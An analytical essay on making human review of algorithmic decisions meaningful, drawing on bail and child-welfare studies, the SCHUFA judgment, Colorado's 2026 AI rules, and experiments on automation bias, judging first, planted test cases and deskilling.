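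Blame can have the same effect even when an officer has plenty of time. A mistake is seen as the system's if the officer followed it, but as the officer's own if the officer overrode it. Suppose wrongly overriding the system brings the officer four times as much blame as wrongly following it, and let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong. The expected blame is p × 1 for following the system and (1 − p) × 4 for overriding it, so overriding is safer for the officer only when p is above 80%. But a wrong decision costs 1,000 euros in either direction, so the officer ought to override whenever p is above 50%. An officer who is 75% sure that the system is wrong will therefore confirm its answer to avoid blame.

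### Judges, call screeners and job advisers

Studies of real decisions show that people depart from scores quite often, though not always for good reasons.

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, release without a money payment became the default, and judges had to give a reason for setting stricter terms. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) compares cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases, apart from the effect of the scores themselves. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation have less to fear from critics if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

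The cover had only a limited effect. Stevenson used data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the law clearly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. Judges can also use their freedom to override the default unfairly. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that they overrode it more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

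Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) examines what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Age was part of the reason. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who is lenient despite a young defendant's high score may understand the score perfectly well but be weighing blame as well as risk. An agency that counts every override as an error would miss this.

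The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether the county should investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the score's inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and found that screeners had been less likely to follow the wrong ones, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

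Nobody had told the screeners which scores were wrong. They could probably tell because they had heard the caller's allegations and read other records, which they could compare with the score. This evidence covers only one county and one kind of fault, and errors built into a model's training data may be much harder to notice. Still, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same hotline, also found that screeners improved on the tool in one respect. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, and the screeners' actual decisions reduced it to 9%.

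In Polish job centres, by contrast, advisers changed the software's category for fewer than 1 in 100 unemployed people. We can't be sure what explains the difference, because the places differed in many ways. But the Allegheny screeners could use their own evidence, while many Polish advisers had neither the time nor the backing to do the same.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness but does not lend money. The people it scores are not its customers. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case that made SCHUFA famous among privacy lawyers. A lender refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. She asked the company what data it held about her and told it to erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score, 85.96%, and a general account of its method, but withheld the rest as a business secret.

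The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse refused her request, so she took the case to the Wiesbaden Administrative Court. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the score was the kind of automated decision that Article 22 of the GDPR bans.

Two parts of the test were fairly easy to meet, since software produced the score and a refused loan is a serious matter. The harder part was whether the score was a decision at all. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could argue that its own staff were involved.

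On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that the score was itself a decision. It relied on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, so a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The test is how much the final outcome depends on the score, so a signature at the bank doesn't help SCHUFA.

The Court also gave a practical reason. The GDPR entitles people who face an automated decision to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank had made a decision, the applicant could not have demanded that information from SCHUFA. The bank would have had to provide it, but couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court called this gap a "lacuna in legal protection". Treating the score as the decision gives the duty to explain it to SCHUFA, which knows how the score works.

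Credit scoring can still be legal after the judgment, because a score can fall under one of Article 22's exceptions. Whether German law provided such an exception was part of the dispute.

As Verfassungsblog points out, the test depends on how the recipient uses the score. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the score is a decision only at the first bank. This is a problem for SCHUFA, which has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not yet know who will use the score or how. Landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores. One solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. American law requires agencies to disclose a person's score and the main factors that lowered it, whatever the score is for.

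Whether the score settles the outcome is also hard to measure when the system is usually right. Suppose a system recommends 50 refusals and 48 of them are correct. Careful officers who ignored the system would refuse about 48 of these claims, and officers who confirmed every recommendation would refuse all 50. Their agreement rates would be nearly the same, even though the score settles the outcome only for the second group. Agreement rates are much more informative for the agency's 300 deferred refusals, where careful officers should agree only about 40% of the time.

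### Colorado's presumption

Showing that a lender draws strongly on a score requires knowing how its staff make decisions, which a person who was refused a loan can't easily find out. Colorado has shifted this burden to the organisation.

Colorado's first AI law, from 2024, would have required companies that used high-risk systems to take reasonable care. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the governor signed a narrower replacement centred on transparency on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when a system "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services and benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The person affected must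 then be notified and, if the decision goes against them, given an explanation of the system's role and a chance to correct the data. They can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person who does not default to the system's output.

Colorado's law is much broader than California's rules because it can cover a decision even when a competent person made it, as long as the score had a real influence on it. It also has no exemption for small organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

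The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter. Under Rule 6.2, if an organisation reviews a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person "before or during the decision-making process", the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision.

The organisation can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists evidence that this person:

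- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had the relevant expertise
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires whoever the software ranked first and checks nothing more, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

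The last item on the list worked differently in the August draft. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's account of that draft, explains that the presumption would have applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, so an employer that went against the score would not have had to rebut anything. In the adopted text, going against the score seems to be only one kind of evidence.

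That is an improvement, because a score can influence even a decision that contradicts it. Suppose the agency's system recommends "pay, 70%" and the officer refuses. The officer has formally overruled the system, but may have refused because 70% looked worryingly low, in which case the score still influenced the decision.

Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, reports that one version of the August draft would have let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The items Staney quotes from the adopted rules don't include this one, but such a record would be good evidence of an independent review.

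The presumption will sometimes be false, because people can see a score and ignore it, as Kentucky's judges often did with risk scores. But the organisation knows how its staff work and can keep records, while a rejected applicant knows almost nothing about how the decision was made. A wrong presumption also does little harm. Without implying that the decision was wrong or discriminatory, it brings the decision under the law, so the organisation owes the person an explanation and the chance of a review.

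The law's exemptions are a bigger weakness. One is for tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, although a summary that omits a claimant's explanation could do as much harm as a low score. Another is for activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. An organisation could try to describe a model that looks for invalid claims as fraud prevention, and then argue that the law doesn't apply to a suspension based on the model's score.

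### Objections and a lawsuit

Business groups thought the rules went too far. In July CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that counting any factor that is more than trivial sets a much lower bar than California does. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption and give companies at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw said was not binding and gave companies nothing concrete to plan around. At the public hearing on 26 October, technology and banking groups also complained of possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

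The complaint about time is reasonable, since the state adopted the rules only six weeks before they take effect. There is less reason to object to the low threshold for applying the rules, since a higher one like California's makes it easier to avoid them by using a token reviewer.

EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. The final rules are broader than the August draft in at least one respect. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defined financial services as things like loans, bank accounts and payments. The adopted rules expressly add loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

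For now, nobody can enforce any of this. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and Tech Jack Solutions reports that the attorney general agreed on 27 April 2026 to suspend enforcement. The legislature then replaced the law, but the case continued. In early December, Staney described enforcement as still on hold under a court order that lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person who doesn't get an explanation in January can't sue under it.

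### Four ways of showing a score

An organisation that wants its officers to decide for themselves can change what they see, when they see it and what they have to do next. The simplest option is to hide the score. The agency could still use it to choose which claims an officer reads, and the officer's judgment would stay independent. But the officer would lose useful information, because the system is right about 90% of the claims in its 90% band.

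An agency can report a score as a range instead of a single number. If "Refuse, 96%" rests on 50 similar past refusals, of which 48 were right, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 87% to 99%. The range is a fairer description of what the agency knows than "96%", which looks very exact. It is less clear whether the range helps an officer. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain, and a range describes a group of claims, so the officer can't tell from it whether this tenant is one of the exceptions. Ranges seem more useful for deciding who gets a review. A person should decide any claim whose range includes the agency's threshold.

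**The score after a first judgment.** The officer decides and records an answer before seeing the system's. In the 90% band, the system makes 140 errors on 1,400 claims. Suppose that officers working alone are wrong on 4% of these claims, or 56. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 185 claims, with the officer right on about 134 and the system on about 50.

If officers adopted the system's answer whenever they disagreed with it, they would fix 50 errors and create 134 new ones. If a second officer instead examined the 185 disputed claims without knowing which answer came from the system, the agency would pay about 9,250 euros and could prevent up to 50,000 euros of harm. The actual benefit would be smaller, because claims that are hard for the system tend to be hard for officers too, and nobody would notice the claims on which both were wrong.

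**Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.** When only overrides need a written reason, reviewers save work by agreeing with the system. Asking for a reason either way removes that advantage. Suppose a short reason takes two minutes to write, and the agency asks for one on all 400 claims its system recommends refusing each month, including the 100 confident refusals. This would take a little over 13 hours a month and cost about 3,300 euros, so the requirement would pay for itself if it prevented four wrong refusals a month.

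Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. But justifying one's performance in an experiment differs from filling in a box 20 times a day, and officers may start to paste in the same sentence. The agency should at least reject "the system recommended it" as a reason and require the officer to point to something in the file.

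The claim opens with no default answer selected, and the system's recommendation never takes effect just because time has run out. Some outcome still has to apply while the claim waits. The agency can keep paying people who already receive help with the rent. New claimants go without money while they wait, so removing the default works only if the agency has enough officers to keep the queue short.

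Of the four, I expect the missing default and the first judgment to matter most, because they change what the officer does rather than how a number looks.

### A refusal at 96%

Suppose a new version of the agency's software reports confidence to the nearest percent, and it gives "refuse, 96%" for a tenant who already receives help with the rent. The tenant's bank statements show 300 euros arriving every month, which the system treats as undeclared income, but the tenant's brother is repaying a loan.

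Under the agency's basic rule, the refusal takes effect unread because 96% is above the 95% threshold. At 94% an officer would have looked at the statements. The range of 87% to 99% shows how little that difference means, and it includes the threshold, so the claim should go to an officer. (It would also go to one if the agency used the 98% threshold that suits a wrong refusal costing 2,500 euros.)

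Having an officer review cases on the current screen might change nothing. The officer would see "refuse, 96%", then notice the unexplained deposits and take them as support for refusing. Agreeing with the score would be right on average, which makes the habit hard to break.

Under the new arrangement, the rent payments continue and the officer opens the file without seeing the system's recommendation. The deposits still look suspicious, but the officer has no recommendation to confirm, so they call the tenant, hear about the loan and ask for the messages in which the brothers agreed to it. The officer records "pay". The system's recommendation appears only after that, and because it differs from the officer's decision, a colleague also reviews the file.

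Every step leaves a record that would also help an organisation rebut a presumption like Colorado's:

| What the officer does | What the record contains | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the statements and calls the tenant | Documents opened, notes of the call | Independent review of substantial information |
| Spends 12 minutes on the claim | Start and finish times | Enough time |
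| Answers before seeing the score | A time-stamped first answer | A judgment the score didn't shape |
| Gives a final answer and a reason | The reason, with the evidence it relies on | Authority and expertise in practice |

Some of this evidence is easy to fake. An officer can leave a file open for 12 minutes without reading it, and can enter "refuse" as a first answer to every claim that looks difficult. A note of what the tenant said is much harder to invent convincingly, so it should count for more than how long the file was open.

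The agency also has to change how it assigns blame, which it can't do by redesigning the screen. Managers should check a random sample of decisions where officers agreed with the system, as well as those where they overrode it, and treat a careless agreement as seriously as a careless override. If managers question only the overrides, officers will soon stop overriding the system.

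## Arranging the reviewer's work

Many reviewers have none of the advantages of the officer who called the tenant about the brother's loan. That officer had 12 minutes for the claim, could act on what the tenant said, and could disagree with the software without risk.

A reviewer needs authority, time, information beyond the score, competence, and no penalty for disagreeing with the system. Authority has to include gathering evidence as well as changing the decision. An officer who may change "refuse" to "pay" but may not call the claimant or wait a week for a missing payslip can only replace the system's guess with another guess.

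A competent reviewer knows the system's track record as well as the benefit rules. At the invented agency, 180 of the 300 refusals that the system recommends on deferred claims are wrong. Telling officers this error rate takes little effort and is probably more useful than telling them to stay critical.

Penalties for disagreeing can be accidental. Suppose an officer needs 8 minutes to agree with the system and 20 to override it, because overriding takes a phone call and a note. A good officer should disagree with 60% of the recommended refusals, so those claims would take about 15 minutes each on average. A target of five claims an hour, or 12 minutes each, would penalize the best officers even if no manager ever complained about an override.

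### Minutes per claim

If one person has about 140 working hours a month for reviews, the 400 hours for deferred claims need nearly three people. But the agency also needs time for the other safeguards it has reason to adopt:

| Task | Claims | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| First review of deferred claims | 2,000 | 400 |
| Review of confident refusals | 100 | 20 |
| Second review of disputed claims in the 90% band | 185 | 37 |
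| Written reasons where the system recommends refusal | 400 | 13 |
| Total | | 470 |

This comes to 3.4 people, so the agency should hire four. That leaves 90 hours for training, second reviews in the other bands, and claimants who call back with new documents.

If the agency has only one reviewer, that person has 4.2 minutes per claim, and the reviews cost 35,000 euros instead of 100,000. But the deferred claims contain 360 errors. If the hurried reviewer misses just 65 of them (18%), the harm cancels out the 65,000 euros saved.

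An agency with only one reviewer should review fewer claims and review them properly. The 300 recommended refusals take 60 hours to review and contain 180 errors. The other 80 hours are enough to review 400 of the 1,700 recommended payments, which would contain about 42 errors even if chosen at random. A reviewer who gets these 700 claims right therefore catches about 222 errors. A reviewer who spent four minutes on every claim in the queue would have to catch 62% of all the errors to do as well.

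### Advice that professionals ignored

Automation bias is a real problem, but people don't always follow machines too readily. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a European Commission experiment in which 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Germany and Italy chose between applicants. Some of the professionals received advice from an AI, and they hardly followed it.

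In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues used real people as applicants. First, 528 members of the public did two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

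The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Hiring staff earned more if the person they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more. About a third of the professionals worked without AI.

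Even when the AI rated one applicant two full grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. This was expensive for them, as the average results of the applicants they chose show:

| Task and advice | Applicants they chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 |
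| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | none |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | none |

The professionals who worked alone did no better than random selection, and access to the AI did not improve the results. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

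The Commission's summaries of the study give rather different impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the second might think that 1,400 people accepted biased advice without question.

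The advice still affected who got chosen. Working alone, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and male professionals who used it went from favouring women to favouring men. Italian applicants also did worse, especially when the professional was Italian. A small influence on each choice can add up to discrimination if it always favours the same groups.

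The professionals also had little idea how the AI had affected them. Those who said they relied on it were no more likely than the others to follow its recommendations. So an agency can't find out how much a score influences its officers by asking them.

Some caution is in order, because the professionals saw six characteristics of each applicant and had no documents to read and nobody to call. The advice was also probably better than it would be in practice. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals were judging, with no separate test group, whereas a bank's model has to predict the behaviour of people who were not in its training data.

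In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they thought they were better than AI at judging individual situations and "soft" qualities. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Overriding in the wrong places

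An experiment from Zurich suggests part of what that guidance should be. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background, favourite subject and career plans, along with a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were about equally accurate.

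The researchers randomly chose 108 participants whose recommendations counted as their final answers, while the other 184 could adjust theirs. On a scale of 100 ranks, the average error was 17.4 for those who couldn't adjust and 18.0 for those who could, so the human review made the predictions slightly worse.

The cause was that the participants couldn't tell which recommendations were bad, not that they rubber-stamped them. Although the recommendation was already filled in, they changed it 63% of the time. But they adjusted 64% of the more accurate recommendations and only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 ranks. When they did adjust one of the worst, they moved it less. They were also less likely to adjust very high or very low predictions.

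This isn't surprising, since the participants had the same nine facts as the model and never learned how their earlier predictions had turned out. They couldn't have told from a profile that a pupil would do far better than it suggested. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who did notice faulty scores, had heard the caller's allegations.

Being able to adjust the predictions also made people more confident in them. Their confidence averaged 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among those who couldn't adjust. People who could adjust were also more willing to choose the model over the human adviser. Sele and Chugunova see a trade-off, because human involvement can make people more willing to use a system but make its decisions less accurate.

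The participants were not experts, and officers who know the benefit rules might do better, but the same thing could easily happen at the agency. If officers overrode 140 of the 1,400 claims in the 90% band without being able to tell good answers from bad ones, they would fix about 14 errors and create about 126. A sensible rule is that officers should override the system when they can name a fact it didn't have or a rule it got wrong, not just because 90% seems too high.

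That rule should not apply to claims on which the system does badly. In the 70% band it is right only half the time, so the officer should decide the claim without giving the system's answer special weight.

### Judging first

The previous section recommended that officers record their own answer before seeing the system's. The evidence for this comes from laboratory studies and is good but not overwhelming.

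In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's confidence. Others had a design meant to make them think. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient:

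| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the designs made no real difference. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than making people wait.

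On a five-point scale, participants rated the systems that made them think as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for whether they would like to use them often, although those differences could be chance. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so an agency that chose its review screen by surveying staff satisfaction might well pick the worst one.

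The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved at spotting the right ingredient.

A second study, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), tested the order of events more directly. The researchers gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and asked how likely each defendant was to be guilty. One group judged each case and then saw the assessment of a supposed AI, which they could confirm or change. The other group saw the AI's assessment first. The AI was wrong about the third case.

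On that case, 66% of those who judged first got it right on their own, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. But on the other two cases, where the AI was right, only 35% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63% of those who had seen its answers.

Then the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment, and many changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright. Many seem to have chosen "medium" instead, which is tempting when the AI's assessment contradicts the evidence.

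A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged first put the chance of guilt at 18 out of 100, and people who had seen the AI's answer put it at 28.

Judging first protects a reviewer's opinion only until the reviewer sees the machine's advice. If officers can then quietly replace their first answer, much of the benefit will disappear. The agency should keep the first answer on record, so that any disagreement with the advice still reaches a second officer. It should start by hiding the advice on the 300 recommended refusals, because hiding it helps most where it is usually wrong.

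Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, explains why independence matters so much. Let b be the chance that a system makes an error on a given case, and t the chance that the checker misses that error. If the two are independent on each case, the share of cases in which an error gets past both is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance between the system's error rate and the checker's miss rate is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose half of 1,400 claims are easy and half are hard. On the easy half, the system errs on 2% of claims and officers miss 5% of those errors. On the hard half, the system errs on 18% and officers miss 35%. Multiplying the average rates, 10% and 20%, gives an estimate of 28 wrong claims (2%), but the true figure is about 45 (3.2%).

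Officers who judge a claim before seeing the system's verdict will still make some of the same errors as the system, because some claims are hard for everyone. But reading the verdict first adds to these shared errors, and officers are then most likely to make mistakes on the claims the system got wrong.

### Rare errors and planted cases

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

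The effect also occurs among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of the women had cancer, and missed only 12%. They had the skill to see the cancers, but in normal work they hardly ever expected one. (Pesenti's amateur galaxy sorters erred in the opposite direction, so this may not hold for every task.)

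Airports use a remedy called threat image projection. As a real passenger's bag goes through the X-ray machine, software sometimes adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image. A screener who raises the alarm learns at once that the threat was fake, and one who misses it learns of the miss. The airport also gets a detection rate for each screener.

It is much harder to show that the fake threats help screeners catch real ones, because real bombs are extremely rare and nobody can count the weapons that get through unnoticed. There is some support from the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people stay accurate through long stretches with few targets.

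The rarity of errors isn't much of a problem when officers review the agency's deferred claims, because the system gets 18% of them wrong. It is a serious problem when they check automatic payments, because only 20 of the 7,900 are wrong. An officer who samples 100 a month would find an error about once every four months, and by then would be used to finding every file correct.

The agency could plant five invalid claims among those 100. Staff would make them from old files with the names and details changed, and the software would have to prevent these test cases from producing real payments or letters. Reviewing the five claims would take an hour and cost 250 euros, not counting the work of preparing the files.

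Planted cases would also make the agency's error figures more accurate. If officers catch only 70% of the planted errors, they are probably missing about 30% of the real ones too. So if an audit finds 14 wrong payments, the agency should estimate that there were about 20 in total.

Planted errors are less useful for judging one officer. If an officer catches 32 of 40, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the result can't distinguish a mediocre officer from an excellent one. Using it to decide someone's bonus would be unfair and would encourage officers to hunt for test cases instead of reading claims.

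Ghanem also suggests using planted errors to check whether reviewers share the system's blind spots. The check divides the rate at which reviewers miss the system's own errors by the rate at which they miss errors that someone planted independently. If they miss 40% of the system's errors but 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, which means that they share its blind spots, perhaps because they read its answer first. The comparison is fair only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

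### Losing the skill to disagree

Even an alert reviewer may lose skill over the years if software does most of the looking. The most often cited evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues published the study in 2025, and the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives its details. Four Polish centres introduced the software but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared the unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total, done by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

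A drop of six percentage points is large, and the confidence interval (1.6 to 10.5 points) excludes zero, but nobody assigned the patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients and the season may have differed between the two periods. For example, the centres might have started using the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the others even if no doctor got worse.

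A Norwegian trial then failed to find the effect. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
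|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Once it was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Among the six experienced doctors, three improved between the first and last phases and three got worse.

The trial has weaknesses too. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The trial took more than three years, so gains from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. It also measured polyps by the doctor's own estimate of their size, while the Polish study counted adenomas.

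The comparison is informative for experienced doctors, though. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before. In the Norwegian trial, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. So the Norwegian doctors may have lost a little skill, but probably not as much as the Polish study suggests.

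Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may look less carefully during a period when they often have help, and recover when the help stops. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved around the image less when the software was on.

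If that is right, it is a problem for a benefits office, because its officers would have the system's help every day. An easy precaution is to have officers judge every claim before they see the recommendation, so that they keep practising. An agency that shows the recommendation at once could hide it on, say, 100 of the 2,000 deferred claims each month. This would require no extra reviews and would also show whether the officers' unaided accuracy was falling.

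### Approving what an AI agent does

The newest kind of reviewer approves the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. The agent may stop to ask a person for permission. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. Increasingly, a second AI model checks such requests first, or the person gets a short justification with them.

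Giving reviewers a justification for the system's recommendation may not help them judge it. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work by Kim and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

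Lumbroso therefore proposes that agents state what would have changed each important choice. For the tenant with the loan, an agent might write: "Cut the award, because income rose by 300 euros a month. This would be wrong if the deposits are not income." The officer then knows what to ask. A related rule requires agents to list in their reports what they did not verify, such as where the deposits came from.

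This is a good idea with little evidence so far. The main support is three episodes from Lumbroso's own work with AI, which the paper presents as illustrations. A condition the agent suggests can also be convincing but irrelevant, and an officer who checks only the agent's suggestions will miss everything else.

Reviewers also have less time for each request when there are more requests. Suppose the agency had an agent prepare the 2,000 deferred claims, and it asked for permission five times per claim, to open a record, request a document, change an entry, draft a letter and alter a payment. The officers would have to handle 10,000 approvals in their 400 hours, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If the agent needed permission only to alter a payment, which is the most important step, the officers would again have 12 minutes for each approval.

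Approval rates, like agreement rates, are hard to interpret when the system is usually right. Planting bad requests would help show whether a high approval rate comes from a careless reviewer or a good agent.

### Workplaces and laboratories

Much of the evidence about reviewers comes from short online tasks with people who have no stake in the result. The Commission used real professionals but gave them an artificial task. For the main measures, the evidence looks like this:

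| Measure | Evidence from real workplaces | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Case histories such as Robodebt, where volume targets discouraged proper review | None of the experiments here varied it |
| Information beyond the score | Allegheny's screeners noticed faulty scores | Radiologists improved when they saw the patient's history |
| Authority and backing to disagree | Polish job advisers, who lacked backing, rarely overrode | Students who had to account for their accuracy relied less on a faulty aid |
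| Judging first | None here | Buçinca and colleagues and Agudo and colleagues found that it helps when the AI is wrong |
| Planted cases | Evans and colleagues used them to measure misses in a hospital, and airports use them routinely | Practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses |
| Regular work without the system | Indirect, from the colonoscopy studies, which conflict | None here |

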